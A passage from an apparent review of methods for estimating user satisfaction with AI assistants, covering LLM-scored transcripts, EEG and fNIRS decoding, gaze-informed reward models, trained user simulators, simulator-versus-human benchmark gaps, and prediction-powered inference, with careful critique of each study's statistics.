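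The maker also couldn't apply this filter to its unrated conversations, because identifying the badly wrong scores requires the user's rating. The figure to use is therefore the original correlation of 0.65. Hong and Potteiger concede that the exclusion "is not itself a validation", but they still present 0.914 in their abstract as a sign that the original correlation understates the agreement.

The sessions the researchers removed are more informative than the correlation calculated without them. The researchers read the transcripts of all 83 sessions removed from the chat data. The model's predicted rating was too high in 39 of them, and in 23 of those the assistant was fluent and courteous but didn't finish the customer's task. One customer asked where to buy a particular size of a product, and the assistant kept offering guidance without naming a shop. The model predicted a rating of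 4, but the customer gave a 1.

In the other 44 sessions, the predicted score was too low. In 29 of them, this was because the customer was content with how the assistant had handled the problem, even though it remained unsolved. For example, a customer who asked to speak to a human gave a 5, but the predicted score was 2. A few ratings made no sense. One customer called the assistant very helpful but gave a 1, explaining that they had just wanted to press something.

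These disagreements aren't convincing evidence for the method, though Hong and Potteiger argue that they are because one of the other scores often came closer to the customer's rating. Someone who already knows the rating can usually find one score out of five that is closer to it than the overall score. In a fair test, researchers would choose a rule in advance, such as relying on the agent score whenever a customer asks for a human, and apply it to new ratings. The first group of errors should worry a developer more, because credit for courtesy, like the extra credit for cheerful goodbyes, does most harm when the developer selects versions by score.

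### Five scores or one

If the five scores measure different things, they should sometimes diverge. Across the 3,310 sessions that had all five, Hong and Potteiger found that the overall score correlated with the outcome score at 0.94, with the agent score at 0.85 and with the effort score at −0.84, which is negative because more effort is worse. The agent and outcome scores correlated at 0.84.

Some of this overlap is probably real, since a helpful agent often produces a good outcome. But one model gave all five scores after a single reading of the transcript, so its general impression of the conversation could affect every score, as can happen when people fill in questionnaires. Having a separate model give each score, without seeing the others, would show how much of the overlap comes from scoring everything together.

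The extra scores didn't help predict customers' ratings. Among 284 customers whose sessions had every score, the overall score alone correlated with the rating at 0.67, and a combination of all five correlated at 0.65. The five scores may still measure different things, because two scores can predict the rating equally well and differ in the cases that interest an evaluator. In 4.8% of all sessions, for example, the agent score was high and the product score was low, and some of these sessions plainly involved a capable agent dealing with a faulty product.

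The longer survey allowed a more direct check, because it asked about some of the components separately:

- The outcome score correlated at 0.45 with customers' answers about whether the firm had solved their problem.
- The effort score correlated at −0.26 with how easy customers found the contact and at −0.40 with how they rated its speed. If it measured effort in particular, one would expect ease to come out ahead, though with fewer than 90 cases the order could be chance.
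- The product score correlated at only 0.06 with willingness to recommend the product. Recommendation also depends on price and habit, so this leaves the product score unconfirmed and doesn't refute it.

A team with results like these can report overall satisfaction with some confidence, but it shouldn't publish a chart showing "agent" and "outcome" as independent findings. To know which of the two a new version improved, it needs people's answers about each.

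### The customers who gave no rating

The model scored the rated sessions at 3.62 on average and the unrated ones at 2.91. (The paper also gives 2.91 as the average for all sessions. Both figures can't be exactly right, but the discrepancy is only about 0.04.) Hong and Potteiger conclude that the survey overstates satisfaction by missing unhappy customers. They may be right, but both averages are the model's scores, and there are no customer ratings to check them against in the unrated sessions.

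At least two other factors could explain part of the gap. The model tends to mark down sessions that end without a solution, even when the customer is content. If unrated sessions end that way more often, the model will make their customers look less happy than they were. The channels also differ. Of the 537 rated sessions, 432 were rated in the chat service, while the full set includes voice calls, which are longer and more emotional. The model's average error is small in chat but may be larger elsewhere.

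Hong and Potteiger acknowledge that they can't tell how much of the gap comes from real dissatisfaction and how much from using the model outside the range in which they tested it. They are more confident about the gap's direction than its size, which is reasonable because customers in the unrated sessions also seemed to put in more effort. The maker should treat such a gap as a reason to ask a random sample of silent users for ratings, and to correct its averages for who chose to answer.

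They also ran GPT-4.1 only once on each session, so they can't tell how much of the gap between 0.65 and a perfect correlation comes from noise in the model and how much from scoring the wrong thing.

### How body signals are decoded

A transcript contains only what people chose to say. During the conversation, sensors can record reactions that people don't mention.

*Electroencephalography* (EEG) uses electrodes on the scalp to record tiny voltages hundreds of times a second. It shows precisely when the brain reacts, but blinks, jaw movements and other muscle activity easily disturb the signal. *Functional near-infrared spectroscopy* (fNIRS) shines light through the forehead and estimates changes in blood oxygen in the front of the brain. Movement disturbs it less than EEG, but blood flow lags behind brain activity by several seconds. *Eye tracking* uses a camera to record where a person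 looks and for how long.

Researchers decode such recordings much as in the mind-wandering example, but they often use a calibration task to control people's state instead of asking about it. They clean the recording, reduce it to a set of numbers, and train a classifier to tell the known conditions apart. They then apply the classifier where the state is unknown. This last step assumes that a state looks the same in the new situation as in the calibration task, which is the hardest part to establish.

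### Workload and agreement in spoken dialogue

*Decoding Workload and Agreement From EEG During Spoken Dialogue With Conversational AI* (Mihić Zidar, Klug and colleagues, 2026) tested that assumption on four people, two in the workload study and two in the agreement study.

To calibrate the workload classifier, participants alternated between ten seconds of continuous subtraction and ten seconds of rest. The classifier used the strength of two brain rhythms, theta (4–7 Hz) and alpha (8–13 Hz). Theta typically rises and alpha falls when people work harder mentally. On calibration data held out from training, the classifier distinguished subtraction from rest with 67.8% accuracy for one participant and 81.0% for the other, where anything above 54.1% was better than chance.

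Both participants then took part in a ten-round spelling contest with a talking AI, in which the words started with "book" and got harder. Decoded workload rose significantly for one participant, by 0.08 units per round (95% interval 0.04 to 0.11). For the other, it rose until about round seven and then fell, and the overall trend of 0.07 units per round wasn't significant (−0.01 to 0.16). The researchers suggest that this participant gave up when the words became too hard.

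The rising trend fits the idea that a classifier trained on silent arithmetic can detect effort in conversation, but the harder words also took longer to say and came later in the task. The researchers removed signals that their software attributed to muscles and eyes, which makes speaking time a less likely explanation but doesn't rule it out. A better test would put easy and hard words in random order and ask participants how hard each one felt.

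The agreement classifier was less successful. To calibrate it, participants watched a cursor jump around a grid, sometimes towards a target and sometimes away from it, and silently judged each move. The classifier used brain activity from 200 to 650 milliseconds after each jump to distinguish good moves from bad ones, with accuracies of 67.4% and 64.1% against a chance threshold of 56.2%.

In the conversation, an AI completed sentences with expected or unexpected words, such as "soup" or "mold". The classifier's output rose and fell continuously, with no clear response to those words. It did much the same when the researchers ran it continuously on its own calibration data, so the change of task can't fully explain the result. The classifier had learned to interpret the half-second after a known event, and ordinary speech has no marker showing which half-second to use.

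Calling this signal "agreement" would also be a construct-validity problem, even if the decoding had worked. A participant can find the word "mold" surprising without disagreeing with anything, and can disagree with a claim they expected to hear. Mihić Zidar and colleagues saw no basis for a statistical analysis of this part of the study, and they present the whole study as a test of feasibility.

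### From one person's brain to another's

A larger fNIRS study shows how much reading a person's state depends on having data from that person. *Towards Reinforcement Learning from Neural Feedback* (Santaniello, Russell and colleagues, 2025) recruited 25 people and excluded two from the analysis. The participants watched or controlled a robot arm, a lunar lander and the game character Flappy Bird. In the watching condition, the software made the robot or character perform well for a while and then fail to varying degrees.

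The researchers divided the recordings into windows of roughly five to seven seconds and described each window with 48 numbers, such as the average and slope of each signal. They then trained models to predict how well the robot or character was performing. They scored the models with F1, which combines the share of a model's detections that are correct with the share of real cases it finds. The F1 expected by chance was about 0.50 for two levels of performance and 0.33 for three.

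| Data used for training | Two levels | Three levels |
|---|---|---|
| The same person | 0.79 | 0.75 |
| A group that includes the person | 0.67 | 0.46 |
| Other people only | 0.49 | 0.29 |
| Other people, plus 20% of the person's own data | 0.55 | 0.41 |

The figures in the second row come from the abstract, and the last two rows are averages over the six conditions listed in the paper. The models did no better than guessing for a new person. The paper reports that adding some of that person's data improved F1 by 17% for two levels and 41% for three. These are relative gains, and the result for two levels was still only slightly better than chance.

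The results for familiar people may also be slightly inflated. Each window started only one or two seconds after the previous one, so neighbouring windows shared most of their data. Unless the researchers kept overlapping windows together when splitting the data into training and test sets, a model could score well partly because it had trained on much of the same data it was tested on.

The models predicted the performance of the robot or character, which isn't a human state. A viewer's brain might respond to the failure, to a sudden movement on the screen, or to renewed attention after a dull stretch, and some participants called the watching tasks boring. Santaniello and colleagues want to use such signals to train robots and other agents without asking people for ratings. To show that the signal contains a judgment, they would need cases in which viewers disagree about the same performance,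 and a model whose predictions match each viewer's opinion rather than what happened on the screen.

Given these results, body signals would play a modest role in evaluating the invented assistant. Its maker could invite twenty tenants to a laboratory, calibrate the sensors on each, and learn when they struggle. But it couldn't extend the result to the other 10,000 conversations, because a decoder needs recorded body signals and those users wore no sensors.

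### Predicting the recording itself

A model can fill that gap by predicting the recording of a body signal from the content that people saw or heard. This adds a step, because a state or preference is then inferred from the predicted signal instead of a recorded one.

*Seeing Eye to AI* (Lopez-Cardona, Segura and colleagues, 2024) uses models that predict people's eye movements for any text. Other researchers trained these models on data from reading experiments, in which cameras recorded how long people looked at each word, how often they looked at it, and how much time they spent before moving on. The paper's method, GazeReward, gives the predictions to a reward model together with the text, so nobody's eyes are tracked while they read the chatbot replies.

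For each word or part of a word, the eye-movement model supplies between one and five numbers. A small neural network converts them into the same format that the reward model uses for text. GazeReward then either places the converted numbers before the text or adds them to the representation of each word. The reward model trains on pairs of replies in the usual way, by minimising

−log σ(r_preferred − r_rejected)

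Here r is the score it gives a reply, and σ converts the difference between two scores into the probability that people prefer the first. The loss shrinks as the preferred reply's score moves further above the other's.

Lopez-Cardona and colleagues report gains of more than 20% in the accuracy of predicted preferences across two public datasets, each with about 6,000 training pairs. The simulated eye movements are calculated from the same text that the reward model already has, so they can't contain any new information about the reader. They can help by marking words that people tend to find difficult or important, which a reward model with limited data might not identify on its own.

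GazeReward uses eye movements predicted from text to make slightly better predictions of average preferences. It doesn't observe the reader, so if a calm tenant and a terrified one receive the same message about an eviction, the predicted eye movements will be identical. An evaluator therefore shouldn't describe the result as feedback from users' eyes.

TRIBE, a model developed at Meta, applies the same idea to the brain. It is a *brain encoder*, so it takes a video and predicts the activity that a functional MRI scanner would record in a viewer. Decoders such as those in the EEG and fNIRS studies work in the opposite direction and infer a person's state from the recording. An encoder is tempting for evaluators because it could estimate an audience's response to any video without recruiting viewers.

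In a test on 48 videos, however, TRIBE's predicted response did not track which parts viewers replayed. This doesn't contradict its ability to predict brain scans, because scans and replays are different signals. A person may replay a passage because it was exciting, useful or hard to hear, and a loud noise can cause a strong brain response without making anyone want to hear it again.

Validity can fall quickly along such a chain. Suppose an encoder's predictions correlate with real brain activity at 0.6, and brain activity correlates with replays at 0.3. If the predictions are related to replays only through brain activity, their correlation with replays will be 0.6 × 0.3, or 0.18. If brain activity is unrelated to replays, even an encoder that predicts brain activity perfectly will fail to predict replays.

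The null result can't show which link failed. Researchers could find out by scanning people while they watch the same videos and comparing the real recordings with the replays. If the real recordings track the replays, a more accurate encoder might too. If they don't, the evaluator needs a different signal, or could train a model on the replays.

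## Building simulated users that have and report states

All the state models described so far need a record of a real person, such as a transcript or a brain recording. A new version of the assistant has no users yet, so there is no record to score.

If the maker replays old conversations to the new version, the first message of each still works because the user wrote it before seeing any reply, but the second often doesn't. Suppose the old version told a tenant that her landlord had waited too long to claim, and she wrote back, "So I can throw the letter away?" If the new version first asks when she moved out, her recorded message doesn't answer the question. A simulated user can supply the answer she would have given, and can do this for thousands of conversations.

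Naous, Boutilier and colleagues (2026), in *Training User Simulators with Latent Intrinsic Feedback*, write the probability of a whole conversation as a product over its turns:

P(conversation) = ∏ P_user(next message | conversation so far) × P_assistant(next reply | conversation so far, next message)

The maker can run the new assistant to get the second factor, but it has to estimate the first from people who talked to older versions. The simulated user therefore has to predict how people would respond to replies that may be unlike any in the old logs.

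### Prompting, imitation and hidden states

The quickest way to simulate a user is to prompt a capable language model to play one. But developers train these models to be helpful and explicit, and real users are often neither. Naous and colleagues compared simulated messages with real ones on ten statistics, such as length and variety of vocabulary, and combined the results into a score where 1 is a perfect match. Prompted versions of Google's Gemma 3 scored between 0.51 and 0.59. Gemini 3.1 Pro, a much larger model, scored only 0.64.

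A developer can instead train a model on logged conversations to predict what the user wrote next. Gemma models trained this way scored between 0.75 and 0.86. The choice of simulator also affects assistants that learn from simulated conversations. *Quantifying the Utility of User Simulators for Building Collaborative LLM Assistants* (2026) compared an assistant trained with this kind of simulator to one trained with a prompted simulator. In a study with real people, the first assistant won 57.3% of the time, give or take 3.8 points.

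A simulator that imitates users is hard to direct toward a particular task, though Naous and colleagues reduce this problem by giving it a one-sentence statement of what the user wants. It also produces only messages, so an evaluator still has to work out whether the simulated user is satisfied.

A hidden state addresses the second drawback. Before each message, the simulator writes a description of the user's state, which the assistant never sees. If c is the conversation so far, z the hidden state and u the next message, then

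P(z, u | c) = P(z | c) × P(u | z, c)

The simulator first generates a state, z, that fits the conversation, then a message that fits both the conversation and z. An evaluator can read z directly. But the same two steps work for any text the simulator might write before the message, so they don't make z a human state. Whether z resembles anything a user felt depends on the labels or rewards used in training.

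### HumanLM's six states

*HumanLM* trains a model with 8 billion parameters to describe a user along six dimensions:

- *belief*, what the user thinks is true
- *goal*, what the user wants to achieve
- *value*, what the user cares about in general
- *stance*, the user's position on the matter at hand
- *emotion*, what the user feels about it at the time
- *communication*, how the user builds a response, for example by asking a question or offering evidence

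Value and stance are separate because they can diverge. Somebody who values honesty may still tell a child that Santa Claus is real.

Nobody asked the users about these states. An LLM judge supplies the reward by comparing the model's descriptions with what the user actually wrote:

1. The model reads a post, usually with a profile of a real user who responded to it, and writes several alternative descriptions of one dimension, such as emotion.
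2. The judge picks out one to three points about emotion from the user's real response. It scores each description from 0 to 1 for how well it covers them, and penalises unsupported additions.
3. The training algorithm makes the descriptions that scored above the rest more likely.

The judge rates all the alternative descriptions together because it rates them too highly one at a time. For example, it might give full marks to "direct, without explanation" even though another description also captures the user's sarcasm.

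The model also trains on writing whole responses, which the judge scores in much the same way. If the model were rewarded only for whole responses, one that got only the stance wrong could earn the same score as one that got only the emotion wrong, and the score wouldn't indicate which part to change.

The paper tests *HumanLM* on news comments, book reviews, Reddit threads, political blogs, emails and chatbot conversations. Another LLM judge scored how well each simulated response matched the real one, from 0 to 100. *HumanLM* averaged 13.2, compared with 10.4 for a model rewarded only for whole responses and 6.5 for a model trained to imitate responses. The 16.3% improvement the paper reports is *HumanLM*'s average lead over the best alternative on each dataset. The paper acknowledges that all these scores are low, so even the best simulator missed most of what a particular person said.

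*HumanLM*'s lead almost disappears on chatbot conversations, which matter most for evaluating an assistant. It scored 6.08 there, and the best alternative scored 5.83. On emotion, it scored 12.8, slightly below the 13.2 that plain imitation scored. The reason may be that the chatbot data came without user profiles, so the model had less information about each person.

In one test, 111 participants wrote a response to a Reddit post and then rated how closely three simulated responses resembled their own. *HumanLM* got the highest rating in 41.4% of cases, compared with 30.6% and 27.9% for the other two models. Three equally good models would each get about a third. Neither of the other models was trained to imitate responses, so the evidence that aligning states works better than imitating responses comes from LLM judges. The participants also rated only how similar the texts were, not whether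 the model had described their beliefs or emotions correctly.

### A simulator that rates the assistant

Naous and colleagues built a simulator for chatbot conversations whose hidden state evaluates the assistant's latest reply. It has five components:

- an internal thought in the first person
- a rating from 1 to 5
- whether the assistant followed the instructions: yes, no or partially
- a reaction: critique, praise or neutral
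- a summary of the feedback in two to five words, left empty when the reaction is neutral

In one example, a user wants help with a browser extension and the assistant misunderstands the request. The hidden state contains a rating of 2 and the summary "Misunderstood my setup", but the user's next message is just "try something different". A system given only the message would have to guess what went wrong.

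The training data come from WildChat, a public collection of a million conversations with ChatGPT. Removing toxic, non-English and repetitive conversations left about 136,000. WildChat doesn't record what users thought, so Gemini 3.1 Pro filled in the five components. It read each conversation up to and including the user's next message, then inferred a state that could have produced that message. Its instructions limited it to faults a person could spot at a glance, which makes sense because users often miss errors. It produced about 239,000 states, of which 14% contained a critique and 1% contained praise.

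The simulator therefore learned from states inferred by another model rather than reported by users. The first pair of columns in the table gives the correlation between the simulator's ratings and Gemini's on conversations outside the training data, so it measures agreement with Gemini, not with users. The second pair uses 909 conversations, about maths tutoring or writing documents, that users had rated themselves.

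| Size of Gemma 3 model | Gemini's ratings: prompted | Gemini's ratings: trained | Users' ratings: prompted | Users' ratings: trained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 billion parameters | 0.37 | 0.39 | 0.24 | 0.38 |
| 12 billion | 0.37 | 0.43 | 0.30 | 0.40 |
| 27 billion | 0.42 | 0.45 | 0.34 | 0.38 |

Gemini 3.1 Pro, prompted to play the user, reached 0.49 against its own inferred ratings. Naous and colleagues note that their largest simulator comes close to this, though it is a much smaller model. But Gemini had the advantage of predicting labels it had written itself, although it had seen one more message when it wrote them, so the 0.49 doesn't show that it would predict users' own ratings better than the simulator would.

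Measured against the users' ratings, which are more informative, training clearly helped the two smaller models. The largest model's gain over prompting was 0.04 (95% interval −0.02 to 0.10), so it may be zero. Larger trained models matched Gemini's ratings more closely, rising from 0.39 to 0.45, but not real users' ratings. Past a certain size, the simulator may mostly be learning how Gemini rates conversations.

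In both tests the simulator read real people's conversations, so it worked like the state models in the previous section. Its ratings of conversations it has written itself are harder to check, because there is no real user to say whether they are right.

The verbal parts of the hidden state made the messages more lifelike but did not improve the ratings. A 12-billion-parameter simulator trained to produce only a rating scored 0.45 against Gemini's ratings, compared with 0.43 for one that produced all five components. Hidden states also made simulators a little less likely to complain. The largest simulator with hidden states criticised the assistant in 56% of the turns where the real user had done so, compared with 61% for its counterpart without them. Both missed many of the real users' criticisms, so either would make an assistant look somewhat better than it is.

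The simulator's ratings can also serve as a reward for training an assistant. Developers usually run a separate LLM judge for this, and using the simulator's ratings instead cut the computation from 5.48 × 10¹⁹ to 2.45 × 10¹⁹ operations. Before training, the assistant met 28.8% of the requirements on a set of checklists. It met 41.4% after training with the simulator's ratings and 41.1% after training with the judge. That difference is within the noise, so the advantage of the simulator's ratings is the reduced computation. Gemini marked the checklists, and no people tried either trained assistant.

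### Inferred states and reported ones

*ThoughtTrace* (Jin, Li and colleagues, 2026) provides data that help show how much a model misses when it infers a person's state from a conversation. In the study, 1,058 people chatted with one of 20 language models about tasks they chose. During the conversation, they privately noted why they sent a message or how they reacted to a reply, producing 10,174 notes.

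The researchers then asked three leading models to infer the notes from the conversations. An LLM judge scored the guesses from 1 to 5, where 2 means minimal overlap with the real note and 3 means partial overlap. The guesses averaged 2.93 for reasons and 2.54 for reactions, even though the models could usually read the user's next message when guessing a reaction. Users also kept much of their dissatisfaction to themselves. The notes contained about 1,000 instances of it, compared with only 450 in the messages from the same conversations.

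This finding makes it likely that states inferred from WildChat understate silent dissatisfaction, which is the kind an evaluator most needs a model to find. *HumanLM* is open to the same objection, since its judge gives credit only for what shows in the user's response. The finding doesn't directly test Gemini's labels, though, because a model can misjudge why somebody disliked a reply and still rate the reply correctly. Writing notes may also have made the participants more critical than usual, as Jin and colleagues point out.

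Users' reported thoughts can help a simulator predict their next messages. When Jin and colleagues gave the three models the users' notes as well as the conversation, the similarity between predicted and actual next messages rose from 21.6 to 30.6 on a 100-point scale. A simulator for a new assistant has no such notes, so it must generate its own.

*MIMESIS* (Phan, Huynh and colleagues, 2026) describes a simulated user, built at Meta, that learns from the participants' notes to write a private thought before each message. It also practises 13 awkward habits found in the same conversations, such as gradually shifting the goal or refusing to answer a clarifying question. The notes are a better source than inferred states, but the simulator's thoughts are still predictions, as Phan and colleagues acknowledge. They test how closely its behaviour resembles people's, but don't ask anyone whether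 its thoughts were right.

### Simulated customers and real ones

The largest comparison of simulated users with people uses τ-bench, a test in which an AI agent handles customer-service requests about flights or online orders. A language model normally plays the customer. In *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks*, Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2026) recruited 451 people to play the customer instead, and compared them with 31 simulated users on the same 165 tasks with the same agent.

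The agent succeeded in 63.6% of conversations with people and in up to 77.8% with simulated customers. Most general-purpose models made the agent's job easier than people did. They tended to volunteer details early and seldom pushed back when something went wrong. Only 1% of GPT-4o's messages were short, compared with 29% of people's, and 49% were polite, compared with 15%.

A simulator could match the human success rate by accident if it made easy tasks harder and hard tasks easier. To check for this, Zhou and colleagues sorted the tasks into five bands of difficulty and calculated

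calibration error = Σ (share of tasks in band) × |simulated success rate − human success rate|

GPT-4o had the smallest error, at 9.6 percentage points, hardly worse than the 8.1 points for people compared with other people. But it had one of the lower scores for communication style, so a simulated customer can sound quite unlike a person and still make tasks about as hard as a person would. An evaluator who needs only success rates should therefore check those directly and worry less about style.

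The simulated ratings were less reliable. GPT-5.1, which the researchers examined in detail, rated the agent's human-likeness 1.11 points higher than people did, a gap of 55% of the scale's length. It also rated its willingness to use the agent again 0.83 points higher. People and models rated the same conversations, so easier conversations can't explain these differences. The paper's description of simulated feedback as "uniformly more positive" is too strong, because GPT-5.1 was slightly stricter than people about whether the agent had completed the task.

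The benchmark's measure of success has problems too. It checks whether the final database matches the expected one, but people considered 70.6% of the conversations that failed this check successful. The gap between 63.6% and 77.8% is therefore a difference in pass rates on this check, and it doesn't measure how many more customers would have been satisfied.

Zhou and colleagues found that models trained to simulate users did worse than many prompted models. They combined behaviour, task outcomes and ratings into an index from 0 to 100. People scored 92.7 when compared with other people, while the best simulator, a prompted DeepSeek-V3.1, scored 76.0. UserLM, which was trained to imitate users in WildChat, scored 62.0, and a version of HumanLM scored 46.9.

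The tasks differ, which may explain why this seems to conflict with the finding that training makes messages more lifelike. A simulated customer in τ-bench has to follow written instructions and keep facts such as booking details consistent, and small models trained on open-ended text are bad at this. UserLM, for example, sometimes introduced itself as the customer-service agent. The version of HumanLM tested had learned from opinions on Reddit, so its score is poor evidence of how well the method would work for simulating customers.

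Prompting was not an easy fix. Zhou and colleagues tested GPT-5 mini on 50 tasks with a prompt describing how real customers had behaved. Some of its behavior became more like people's, but the index fell from 70.9 to 64.6 and the calibration error rose from 18 to 29 points.

Training aimed at difficult behaviour looks more promising. Phan and colleagues give an agent's success rate with human customers as 63.6%. The rate rose to between 82% and 84% when three leading commercial models played the customer, but stayed within 10.3 points of the human figure with trained simulators. Zhou and colleagues measured the same 63.6% with an older agent, GPT-5.2, while Phan and colleagues used GPT-5.5. If Phan and colleagues took the human figure from the earlier study, some of the gap reflects a better agent rather than easier customers. They also used their simulator to train assistants, but tested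 those assistants only on other simulators.

The human data in the comparison also have limits. The 451 participants were acting out a customer's problem with no money at stake, so they may have been more patient than a real customer with a cancelled flight. Most were English-speaking Americans, and a simulator may fit other groups less well.

### High correlations with wrong effects

Evaluators often want to know how a change in the assistant alters what people do, such as whether more confident wording makes them more likely to rely on its answers, and whether this depends on the topic. Rel-A.I. tested this with 50 people. They saw a question and the opening words of an AI's answer, such as "I'm certain it's", and decided whether to use the answer or look it up themselves. The study measured a reliance rate for each combination of five topics and three levels of confidence, giving 15 rates.

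Wang and Hu (2026), in *Can LLM User-Proxies Stand In for Humans in Reliance Measurement?*, put the 90 questions to language models. They asked for a choice between A and B and swapped the letters halfway, because models can favour a letter whatever it stands for. In the worst case, the swap alone changed a reliance rate by almost 25 points. Some of the averaged results, in per cent, were:

| Subject and wording | People | Mistral Small | Qwen 72B |
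|---|---|---|---|
| College maths, certain | 90.1 | 43.2 | 55.2 |
| Philosophy, certain | 89.1 | 52.6 | 13.1 |
| Law, certain | 83.3 | 33.4 | 1.8 |
| College maths, unsure | 14.6 | 13.5 | 0.9 |
| Philosophy, unsure | 6.2 | 14.5 | 0.0 |
| Law, unsure | 7.3 | 7.3 | 0.0 |

Mistral Small came closest to people, but its 15 reliance rates were still off by 22.5 points on average. Wang and Hu also compared the rates for every pair of subjects at each level of confidence. For example, people who saw a confident answer relied on it 6.8 points more in maths than in law, while the difference for Mistral Small was 9.8 points. Across all 30 differences, Mistral Small's average error was 8.3 points.

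For comparison, if researchers repeated the study with new people, sampling noise alone would produce an error of about 3.5 points. Nobody has rerun the study, so this figure is an estimate that treats all decisions as independent. Assuming that the subject makes no difference would produce an error of 4.6 points, the average size of the real differences. An evaluator would therefore have been more accurate making that assumption than asking the best of these models.

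Yet the models' rates had high rank correlations with people's, 0.84 for Mistral Small and 0.87 for Qwen 72B, because wording has a far larger effect than subject. People relied on confident answers at least 83% of the time and on unsure ones at most 15% of the time, whatever the subject. The 15 rates form 105 pairs, and 75 of them compare different levels of confidence. A model that merely relies more on confident answers gets those 75 in the right order. The other 30 pairs compare subjects at the same level of confidence, and they have little influence on the coefficient. A rule that ignored subject and used only the average rate for each level of confidence would reach 0.94.

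Rank correlation also does not measure the size of a difference. Qwen 72B correctly ranked maths above law for confident answers, but by 53 points instead of 7.

The maker of the invented assistant could easily make this mistake. Its simulated users' ratings might correlate well with real ratings overall because they are correctly low for conversations about evictions and high for conversations about recipes. That correlation would be little evidence that the simulated users can detect a small difference between two versions of the assistant handling the same eviction.

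In a related test, Wang and Hu gave the models personalities by adding descriptions of different users to the prompt. The average error of one small model's rates fell from 37.8 to 20.0 points, but its error on differences between subjects rose from 10.3 to 17.2. Adjusting simulated users until their average looks right could therefore make them worse at comparing conditions.

These were open models with at most 72 billion parameters, well behind the best current ones, and newer models may do better. The human data are also limited, since only eight of the 30 differences between subjects were clearly distinguishable from zero. The study is good evidence against trusting these particular models, and its comparison with the "no difference" rule would be a simple way to test any successor.

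### Predicting the response to a chosen action

Rel-A.I. is useful for testing simulated users because the experimenters chose what the AI would say. In *The Social World Model Evaluation Gap*, Jiang and Wang (2026) reviewed 113 works on *social world models*, which predict how another person or agent will behave. They searched for evaluations in which the system or experimenter chooses an action, a real person responds, and the researchers compare that response with a model's forecast of it. They could classify the main evaluation in 106 of the works.

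| What the main evaluation tested | Works |
|---|---|
| Whether the model recognises what somebody thinks or feels now | 25 |
| Whether the system achieves its goal | 40 |
| Whether the model predicts what followed actions in recorded data | 32 |
| How a person responds to an action the system or experimenter chose | 9 |

Only two of the last nine scored a forecast that met the conditions. One predicted how learners would respond to randomly chosen teaching steps in an educational game, and the other predicted how much people would trust a robot after a randomly chosen demonstration. Neither used a language model. Jiang and Wang then read every experiment in the 25 works that did and found none that qualified.

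Recorded conversations can't easily replace such a test. Suppose the assistant apologises mostly to users who are already angry. In the logs, apologies come before low ratings, so a simulator trained on the logs may give a low rating after any apology. The maker might then remove apologies that would have calmed users. In the notation of causal inference, the logs give P(Y | h, a), the probability of response Y when action a happened to follow history h, but the maker needs P(Y | h, do(a)), the probability of Y when the maker sets the action to a. The two are equal if the history contains everything that influenced both the action and the response, but the maker can rarely be sure that it does.

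The review doesn't establish how rare such tests are in the whole field. It changed its inclusion rule after assembling the sample, and it found both qualifying studies only through a later search aimed at finding such studies. A second author graded the nine studies without seeing the first author's decisions. The two agreed on seven, and both picked the same two as qualifying.

The maker could adapt an experiment that Jiang and Wang propose for a negotiating assistant. It would choose a point in conversations about rent disputes and write two replies, one asking for the tenancy dates and one giving a provisional answer. Before showing either to a user, it would record three predictions of whether the user will be satisfied. The first would use only the conversation so far, the second only the choice of reply, and the third both. A coin toss would decide which reply the user gets, and the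 user would then say whether they were satisfied.

Each prediction gets a Brier score, (p − Y)², where p is the predicted probability that the user is satisfied, and Y is 1 if they are and 0 if not. A prediction of 0.8 scores 0.04 if the user is satisfied and 0.64 if not, so lower is better. If the third predictor scores lower than the first, knowing the reply improves the prediction. If it also scores lower than the second, the model has learned something about this user's situation beyond which reply is more popular on average.

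The maker would have to run this on a version already in use, since it needs real users. Even a good result wouldn't guarantee good decisions. In the study of the educational game, better predictions of learners' responses led to a teaching policy that earned a lower reward.

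## Correcting the model's scores with a small human sample

The maker of the invented assistant has a state model that agrees only moderately with users, and user ratings of 400 randomly chosen conversations to check it against. Suppose the model's scores average 3.90 on the 10,000 unrated conversations and 3.85 on the 400 rated ones, while the users' own ratings of those 400 average 3.45. The model's scores on the rated conversations are 0.40 too high on average, so the maker can't report 3.90. It could report 3.45, but that would make no use of the other 10,000 conversations.

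*Prediction-powered inference* (PPI) uses both sets. It takes the model's average on the unrated conversations and adds the average difference between rating and score on the rated ones:

corrected mean = 3.90 + (3.45 − 3.85) = 3.50

The name "prediction-powered inference" dates from a 2023 article in *Science*, but *"Calibeating" Prediction-Powered Inference* (van der Laan and van der Laan, 2026) shows that the method is a special case of one statisticians proposed for missing data in 1994.

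### Why a bad model doesn't bias the result

The same sum can start from the users' average:

corrected mean = 3.45 + (3.90 − 3.85) = 3.50

The users' average of 3.45 is already *unbiased*, which means that if the maker drew many random samples of 400, their averages would centre on the true value. The bracket compares the model's scores in the two sets of conversations. Because the sample is random, the bracket averages zero over many draws, so adding it doesn't introduce a bias. In this draw, the model scored the 400 rated conversations slightly lower than the rest, which suggests that the sample contains a few too many bad ones, so the correction raises the users' average by 0.05.

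The result is right on average however poor the model is, even if it scores conversations by the number of commas in them. If it gave every conversation a 5, the bracket would be zero and the maker would be left with 3.45.

A bad model can make the result less precise, though. With n rated and N unrated conversations, the variance of the corrected mean is

Var(score)/N + Var(rating − score)/n

The square root of this is the *standard error*, the typical distance between the estimate and the truth due to random sampling. The ratings have a standard deviation of 1.2, so the users' average alone has a standard error of 0.060. If the scores also have a standard deviation of 1.2 but correlate with the ratings at only 0.3, the corrected mean has a standard error of 0.072, and the maker would have done better to ignore the model. When the standard deviations are equal, this simple version helps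 only if the correlation exceeds about 0.5.

### How much weight to give the scores

A refinement known as PPI++ solves this by multiplying the bracket by a weight, λ:

corrected mean = (average rating) + λ × (average unrated score − average rated score)

A weight of 0 ignores the model and a weight of 1 gives the simple version. Any fixed weight leaves the estimate unbiased, because the bracket still averages zero. The variance is

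σ²/n + λ² Var(score)(1/n + 1/N) − 2λ Cov(rating, score)/n

where σ is the standard deviation of the ratings. The middle term is the noise that the scores add, and the last is the noise that they remove because they rise and fall with the ratings. Setting the derivative with respect to λ to zero gives the best weight:

λ = Cov(rating, score) / [Var(score)(1 + n/N)]

Putting this back into the variance leaves

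(σ²/n) × [1 − r² × N/(N + n)]

where r is the correlation between ratings and scores. The factor in square brackets is never above 1, so with the best weight the model can't make the estimate worse. For the maker's 400 ratings and 10,000 unrated conversations, the results are:

| Correlation | Standard error | 95% margin | Ratings needed for the same precision without a model |
|---|---|---|---|
| No model | 0.060 | 0.12 | 400 |
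| 0.3 | 0.057 | 0.11 | 438 |
| 0.65 | 0.046 | 0.09 | 674 |
| 0.9 | 0.028 | 0.06 | 1,809 |

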